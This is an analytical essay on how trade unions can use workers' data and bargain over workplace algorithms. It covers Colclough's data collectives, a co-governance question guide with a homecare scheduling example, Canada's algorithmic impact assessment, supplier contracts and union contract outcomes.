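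In 2020 Colclough wrote that Calacci's plot of close contacts from the New York test could show workers' relative risk during the pandemic, a more cautious description than the one she and Barria gave a year later. The test showed that several people could pool their records and that an analyst could plot them, but neither account reports any change in working conditions.

Another Calacci project gives better evidence of what pooled data can do. In 2020, workers for the American delivery app Shipt texted in screenshots of their pay, and a program worked out whether the old or the new pay formula applied. Calacci told the Internet Health Report that the records came from hundreds of workers and that the new formula cut pay significantly for 41 per cent of those in the study. The share among all Shipt workers may have differed, because people who suspected a pay cut had more reason to take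 part. But the workers had a precise question that they could answer from their own records.

Calacci also acknowledged that workers' data helps build power only when many people combine it. A union needs enough volunteers, someone to analyse the results and a safe place to keep them. A union that holds members' records also has its own legal duties under the GDPR.

WeClock is probably no longer maintained. *WeClock for Android*, from the WeClock Open-Source Project (2019), includes an early release from October 2019, and in 2022 Calacci described a recent addition. The App Store entry, WeClock (2020), still offers the iPhone version but has a 2020 copyright date and a single rating. A union should test the app on current phones and find out who fixes security faults before asking members to install it. For a dispute over hours, a shared spreadsheet may be enough.

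### Collective rights and data collectives

Colclough wants workers to go beyond single campaigns and form what she calls workers' data collectives. Members would pool data from their employers and from apps such as WeClock, and an elected board would decide how to use it. The collective might compare time worked with wages to find unpaid hours. Colclough suggests that its rules could deny access to union-busting firms and forbid predictive analytics, and she wants a public regulator to audit it.

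She proposes credit unions as possible hosts, since they already manage members' money in trust and had 217 million members worldwide. She quotes a 2019 white paper she co-wrote, which calls it "technically and legally straightforward" for them to hold copies of members' data. But she writes in the same essay that the legal structures for pooling data mostly don't exist. In *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance*, Hsieh, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2024) were still asking how to govern such collectives, keep them going and protect members' privacy. They note that Driver's Seat, the American drivers' cooperative that Colclough held up as a model, had moved under the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research project.

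Her case for collective rights rests on the inferences that employers draw about one worker from data about others, so it doesn't depend on these collectives. Kim and Leavitt, in *Data Rights for Workers*, reach a similar conclusion from American law. They argue that data-protection laws designed for individual consumers would do little to protect workers, even if legislators extended them to the workplace. In April 2026, The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers* reported on scholars who want regulators to recognise workers' collective interests in data.

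Jotwell contrasts two scholars, Veena Dubal, who would restrict employers' use of data more tightly, and Ifeoma Ajunwa, who would give workers lasting rights to the value it generates. Colclough would combine the two approaches by limiting employers and letting a collective's members decide whether to sell data sets for their common benefit. Selling members' data would make it harder for a union to condemn employers who do the same. Limits are the better place to start, because a ban on using location data for discipline protects Asha even if nobody in her union can analyse the data.

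### Do data rights distract unions?

Dencik et al. doubt that data rights should be the focus. They reviewed six documents published by British unions and the TUC between 2018 and 2021, and in 2021 they interviewed senior officials from 15 organisations, including Unison, Unite and the TUC. They chose the organisations for their relevance and through existing contacts, concentrated on work outside the gig economy, and grouped the answers by theme.

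Many officials thought data rights were most useful as part of a collective agreement. The Communication Workers Union accepted a scan-in, scan-out system at Royal Mail on condition that the data would not affect pay. Unison and Prospect agreed with the Environment Agency to limit surveillance in engineers' vans. But a Communication Workers Union official said such agreements are not legally binding, so a company can abandon them when they no longer suit it. The transport union TSSA had restricted vehicle trackers but had no agreement on body-worn cameras.

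Dencik et al. argue that data rights mean little unless workers have real power in the workplace. A union that concentrates on data rights may accept the employer's technology as inevitable and neglect building that power. It may even make a system look legitimate by helping to govern it. One official recognised this danger but said that taking part in decisions could give the union more control from the start.

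Officials interviewed described broken promises and weak bargaining rights, which data rights alone would not fix. The interviews are weaker evidence that pursuing data rights distracts unions from organising. Dencik and her colleagues did not compare unions that pursued data rights with unions that didn't, or measure whether organising suffered, so they show that distraction is a reasonable fear but not that it has happened.

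Their criticism also applies less to Colclough, who wants unions to bargain for collective rights, than to people who would leave each worker to defend her own privacy. But a union has to be fairly strong to win those rights. Dencik et al. cite research showing that workers have shaped new technology more successfully in European countries with strong unions and formal rights to take part in management decisions, such as the rights German works councils have.

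A weak union can still use the life cycle if it starts from a grievance its members already have. If Asha's colleagues are angry about the pace of work, the union can use questions about the wristband to bring them to a meeting and give them a demand to organise around. A small branch would do better to investigate that one device than to complete a worksheet on every system the council owns.

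## Questioning management about its systems and writing the answers into an agreement

Once a union knows what data the employer collects, it needs to find out what the employer's systems do with the data and who can change those systems. Colclough's co-governance guide lists questions to ask management about this. She uses "co-governance" to mean that workers' representatives have a standing role in assessing and adjusting the systems, while the employer stays responsible for them.

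The guide grew out of the 2021 course. Colclough and Barria borrowed five "who" questions from Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, such as who made a system and whom it might harm, and added 14 of their own. By 2023 the guide had seven themes and probably 19 questions. Colclough and Johnston give 21 in their introduction, but 19 in their chapter about the guide, and the full list the Lab published that year also has 19. PSI's current *Co-Governance Guide* (2025) has 27 questions in eight themes. The poor answers in this table are invented.

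| Theme | What the questions should expose | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, tenders and supplier contracts | Systems that workers don't know about, and who built and owns them | "It's only an upgrade." |
| Responsibility | Whether a named manager can explain the system | "Ask IT." |
| Harms and benefits | Whether anyone assessed the effects on workers before launch | "The supplier tested it." |
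| Data protection and rights | Transfers abroad, and breaches of privacy or discrimination law | "We follow the law", with no documents |
| Right of redress | Whether workers can challenge decisions that software helped to make | "My door is always open." |
| System adjustment | Whether the employer can get a harmful system fixed | "We'd mention it to the supplier." |
| Training, skills and competencies | Who helps workers whose jobs change, and whether managers can run the system | "There's a video." |
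| Co-governance | Whether workers get a lasting role and a share of the gains | "We'll keep you informed." |

What these answers have in common is that they give the steward no name, date or document to follow up.

Some of the questions added in 2025 are very good, such as whether workers can see the developers' responses to requests for changes, including any compromise between efficiency and fairness. Other questions were reworded and are now easier to dodge. Stewards used to ask what management's plan was for reassessing a system. Now they ask whether management plans to reassess it, so a manager can just say yes. PSI also dropped a question about how management monitors discrimination, heavier workloads and loss of skills. Stewards should keep the 2023 list at hand for these two points.

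PSI advises beginners to first mark the questions that the law or an existing agreement already answers, then take the questions in order and skip any that don't matter yet. Colclough and Johnston add that stewards should write down, before the meeting, the answers they expect and then compare them with what management tells them.

### Assess, run, check again

The questions are based on a cycle that Colclough and Barria set out in 2021. Before a system goes into use, the employer and the workers' representatives examine its purpose, its data and the risks to individuals and groups. After the employer has run it for a while, both sides evaluate the intended and unintended results and decide whether to adjust the system, reject it or put it back into use. They log every assessment and change, because patterns of discrimination are hard to spot without written records.

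Colclough and Barria don't say how often to repeat the evaluation, or who decides when the union wants to reject a system and management doesn't. An agreement needs to settle both points. They suggest building on works councils where these exist, or on Norwegian unions' long-standing right to a "data shop steward".

They also overstate the ILO's Convention 94 of 1949, claiming that it obliges public authorities to consult shop stewards on procurement. The convention requires consultation with employers' and workers' organisations about the labour clauses in public contracts, which doesn't give a steward a say in which software the council buys.

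Colclough and Barria used Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment to show what an official assessment can leave out. Federal departments fill in this questionnaire to rate the risk of an automated decision system. Colclough and Barria welcomed it but objected that departments did not have to revisit it periodically and that it did not mention workers as actors. The directive, as Government of Canada (2021) published it, required departments to update an assessment only when a system's functions or scope changed. A system can become harmful even if its functions and scope stay the same, for instance when the workforce changes.

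Canada has since dealt with the first criticism by requiring scheduled reviews, though departments choose how often to hold them. The directive already included this requirement when the government proposed further amendments in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The questionnaire has also grown from 81 questions to 106, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

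The criticism about workers still partly holds. The *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the rules to hiring, performance management and security screening of the government's own employees. Workers gained protection, but not a guaranteed role in the assessment. The government's advice on consultation mentions colleagues, clients and groups that represent clients "or other partners", but doesn't name unions. In its guidance on peer review, the Government of Canada (2025) lists researchers from labour unions among the experts a department may use, but a department can choose someone else.

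The scoring gives departments little reason to consult anyone. Consultation counts for 10 of the 75 mitigation points, and a department needs only 60 to reduce its risk score by 15 per cent, so it could consult nobody and still get the reduction. The government also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk can make a system look safer.

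Canadian unions are still asking for a bigger role. PIPSC, a union of public-service professionals, complained that the government had not held a meeting on AI that it had promised unions in 2025. In June 2026 PIPSC called for unions to be included in discussions before departments buy or design systems. A union can also make its own assessment. CUPE, Canada's largest public-sector union, has a form for this in its *Technology and data impact assessment*. The form includes risks such as heavier workloads, surveillance and loss of autonomy, with questions about how likely and how severe each harm is.

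### A homecare schedule in numbers

Colclough and Johnston's main example is a scheduling system for homecare workers. It is meant first to increase the number of clients per worker and second to improve client satisfaction. It uses data on past routes and satisfaction ratings to match efficient routes with clients' "preferences".

Suppose a worker has 450 minutes of visiting time a day. Going from eight clients to ten cuts her average visit by a fifth, from about 56 minutes to 45. If the two extra journeys take ten minutes each and the new routes save no time elsewhere, the average falls to 43 minutes. Some clients may lose more time than the average. If three of the ten still need a full hour, the other seven get less than 39 minutes each, even with no extra travel.

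Colclough and Johnston warn that the preferences could disadvantage workers from minority groups. Workers who don't match them might get the worst hours and more of the sickest clients, whose ratings the system might treat as less important. The risk is hypothetical and depends on how the supplier uses the ratings.

A steward could start with four questions from the guide:

- **What is the system's purpose?** "Efficiency" is too vague, but "ten clients a day instead of eight" gives the union something to negotiate.
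- **Can the responsible manager explain its instructions and data?** The steward should ask whether client ratings affect who gets which shifts.
- **What improvements for workers does management expect?** If the answer is less driving, the union can ask for travel times before and after the launch.
- **How can a worker challenge a decision?** She needs to know who can change her schedule and how quickly.

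Suppose the manager confirms the target of ten clients but promises that no visit will be shorter than the client's care plan requires. The union then has to write that promise into the agreement.

In the 2025 guide, PSI demonstrates this with the question "Who designed and owns these systems?" Before management introduces a technology, the resulting clause requires it to tell all workers about any developers or suppliers with access to their personal data. The clause is narrower than the question because it doesn't cover developers without access to that data. It also has no penalty if management fails to tell them.

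For the homecare workers, the union might propose this invented clause:

> The employer shall not use the scheduling system to plan visits shorter than the client's care plan requires. Each month, it shall give the union the planned and actual length of visits. If more than one visit in twenty is too short, the employer shall return to eight clients per worker until both parties agree on a new schedule.

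The second sentence lets the union check the promise, and the third gives it a remedy. The union's lawyer should still check how the clause fits with the rest of the agreement and who would settle a dispute.

### Finding wording in the Digital Bargaining Hub

Negotiators can also adapt wording from other unions. Public Services International's (PSI's) free Digital Bargaining Hub has "over a hundred" clauses, union guidance documents and framework agreements (PSI, *Building Our Digital Future*). It groups them under eight themes and 28 subthemes, up from seven and 24 in 2023, and is available in English, French and Spanish (PSI, *Digitalisation Resources*).

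Users can read a summary of each theme with examples, or search the clauses and filter them by country, region, sector or organisation. The homecare steward might search for "GPS", then look at the subtheme on data analysis and algorithmic inferences. Subthemes have roughly four entries on average, so she may not find one that fits. She should also check whether the text comes from a signed agreement, because the Hub includes union teaching materials and PSI's own models. A clause that another employer has signed is more persuasive in a negotiation, and the union that won it can tell her whether it worked.

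PSI plans to redesign the Hub, and to offer new training and outreach from 2027 if it gets the funding. American unions already have a larger collection in *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), which reviewed over 500 contracts and includes provisions from more than 175 agreements. Kresge offers them as information rather than model language, a sensible caution for users of the Hub too.

### The Lab's advice to British unions

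In 2023 the Lab applied the same approach to Britain's public services in the TUC's *Digitisation in the public sector*. The Lab used desk research and its interviews from late 2022, but it doesn't give the number of interviewees or explain how it chose them, so the interviews reveal problems but not how common they are.

Interviewees described staff who kept paper records alongside faulty digital ones, and new recruits who made mistakes because they hadn't yet learned where the systems failed. One had taught case managers "workarounds", which meant entering false information to reach the system's next stage. Another complained that an equality assessment had not broken down the effects by gender, disability or caring duties.

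The Lab acknowledges that the interviewees described the consequences of poor systems but often did not discuss remedies. Many of its recommendations therefore come from Colclough's earlier work. They fall into three groups:

- **National policy:** Public bodies would publish their supplier contracts, and both they and the developers would publish human rights assessments. An advisory board with union members would oversee each project until launch. A permanent governance body would then log decisions, hear complaints and approve technical changes.
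- **Collective bargaining:** Agreements would start with four principles. Employers could not sell or transfer workers' data without their explicit consent, all systems would have regular joint oversight, management would be liable for harm, and management would have to be able to explain every system it used.
- **Training:** Unions would offer a foundation course and an advanced one. Some unions were also considering "digital representatives", who, like safety representatives, should have legal rights to inspect documents and take paid time for the role.

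The Lab's clause on selling workers' data would let an employer sell it once workers consented, even though Colclough rejects consent as a legal basis for processing their data. An outright ban would be safer. The governance body also creates a risk for unions, because management could blame them for a change they had approved. The agreement should specify that union approval doesn't reduce the employer's liability.

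The Lab argues that workers would not have needed workarounds if management had consulted them and acted on their feedback. This is plausible, but management can act on feedback only if it has the money and the right to change the software.

### Why the supplier's contract matters

A manager who agrees that the homecare schedule is unfair may still be unable to correct the software, because public employers often license their systems and the supplier controls the code. The contract determines whether the employer can demand a change, how long the supplier has to make it and who pays.

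Colclough, Vinge and Goudriaan argue in Social Europe that without access to the core of a system, it is hard to find errors and bias or to hold anyone responsible. They want contracts to let the public verify how a system works, and to require suppliers to involve the employees who will use it. They give no example of a public body whose contract stopped it from correcting a system, but their reasoning is sound, because a buyer that signs away access can't count on getting it back when something goes wrong.

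The Lab more specifically advises the TUC that contracts should provide for joint control of data, as Colclough had called for in 2020, and give the public body the right to demand changes if a system causes harm. Canada already requires part of this. When its departments license proprietary software for automated decisions, they must keep the right to test it for a specific audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders audit it. These rights don't include changing the software.

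Unions may struggle even to find out who the supplier is. One of the Lab's interviewees reported that a freedom of information request about developers and vendors had failed because the details were commercially sensitive. The Lab suggests that workers request their personal data instead, citing a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. That ruling covers organisations that receive personal data, so a request may not identify a developer that never receives any. Since Brexit, British courts also don't have to follow the court's new rulings.

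The best time to bargain is before the employer invites tenders, so a steward should ask when the current contract ends. In the meantime, the steward can still negotiate. The council may be unable to rewrite the scheduling software, but it can limit the number of visits or stop using client ratings to assign shifts, so management can't refuse these demands by blaming the supplier.

### When management cannot or will not answer

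According to the Lab, managers hesitated at first when workplace representatives used the guide, most likely because they didn't know all the answers. PSI advises stewards to agree on a deadline for a reply. Colclough and Johnston suggest inviting technical staff, the people who negotiated the supplier's contract and the head of the department that uses the system. These steps won't help much if the decisions are made higher up, and the Lab's interviewees felt that their managers had little say over the systems. In that case, the union needs to question the ministry or head office.

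Other managers may know the answers but refuse to give them, and the guide gives a steward no legal power to make them answer. In the United States, EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026) calls on the federal labour board to require employers to disclose all workplace surveillance. Unionised American employers generally have to give a union the information it needs for bargaining, but nearly 90 per cent of the country's workers have no union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). At a June 2026 workshop, Labor Notes (2026), an American network of union activists, taught participants to use Kresge's inventory to draft targeted information requests and turn their demands into contract language.

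An older clause on technological change may also help. In 2026 PSAC, a union of Canadian federal workers, told members whose managers refused to discuss AI to use Article 24 of their agreements. The article requires employers to give 180 days' written notice and consult meaningfully before making technological changes that affect members' jobs. A steward should therefore read the existing agreement before asking for new rights.

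The guide is harder to apply to generative AI, which produces text or images. Question 7 is whether managers can explain how a system works and what data it was trained on. If the council licenses a chatbot built on a large language model, its managers probably can't answer, and the company that sold it may not know either because it licensed the model from someone else. Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary won't show how the model handles a complaint about a homecare worker.

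The explainability principle in the Lab's advice to the TUC has the same problem. It says management should not use a system if management cannot explain how the system reaches its results. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at a particular answer, so applied strictly, the principle would ban all such products. Some unions may want that for decisions about discipline or dismissal. For other uses, a steward would learn more by asking what the employer uses the model for, what data staff enter, whether the supplier may keep it, and who checks the output.

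The union could also ask the council for a trial, such as running 50 old complaints through the chatbot twice, changing only the workers' names the second time, and comparing the summaries. This requires no knowledge of the training data. Canada's rules also focus on how departments use a system. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover a system that summarises a client's information for an official deciding on benefits, but not generative AI that summarises a news article for colleagues.

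### What unions have won

There is now reasonable evidence that unions can win clauses on these subjects. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) presents a survey of 1,634 American union members. About 38 per cent reported at least one contract provision on automated management or surveillance, most commonly a requirement that employers notify workers about the tools. The rest reported none or didn't know, so the true share could be higher.

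The results varied widely between unions. In the service workers' union SEIU, 54.5 per cent of respondents reported a provision, compared with 17.4 per cent in AFSCME, which represents state and local government workers. These figures are rough, because they come from 194 and 125 people respectively. Members who reported more provisions were more likely to feel that they understood the tools and had a say, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. The clauses may have helped, but members who take an interest in technology are also more likely to know what their contract contains.

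Journalists have gone further than notification. The president of the NewsGuild, the American journalists' union, told Axios that it had 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. At Politico, unionised reporters forced management into arbitration over AI tools it had introduced.

A union may have to accept weaker language to get a first agreement. In autumn 2026, more than 6,100 staff at the University of Toronto narrowly avoided a strike. Wexler (2026) reports in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* that their new contract includes a "letter of intent" on AI. The letter recognises the need to protect employees' data, have people review employment decisions, offer training and monitor the effects on administrative work. A member of the union's bargaining team called it "the first point on the board", although the university did not offer outright protection from AI.

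There is no evidence that the co-governance guide contributed to any of these agreements. The American and Canadian unions had their own negotiators and, in Toronto, a credible threat to strike.
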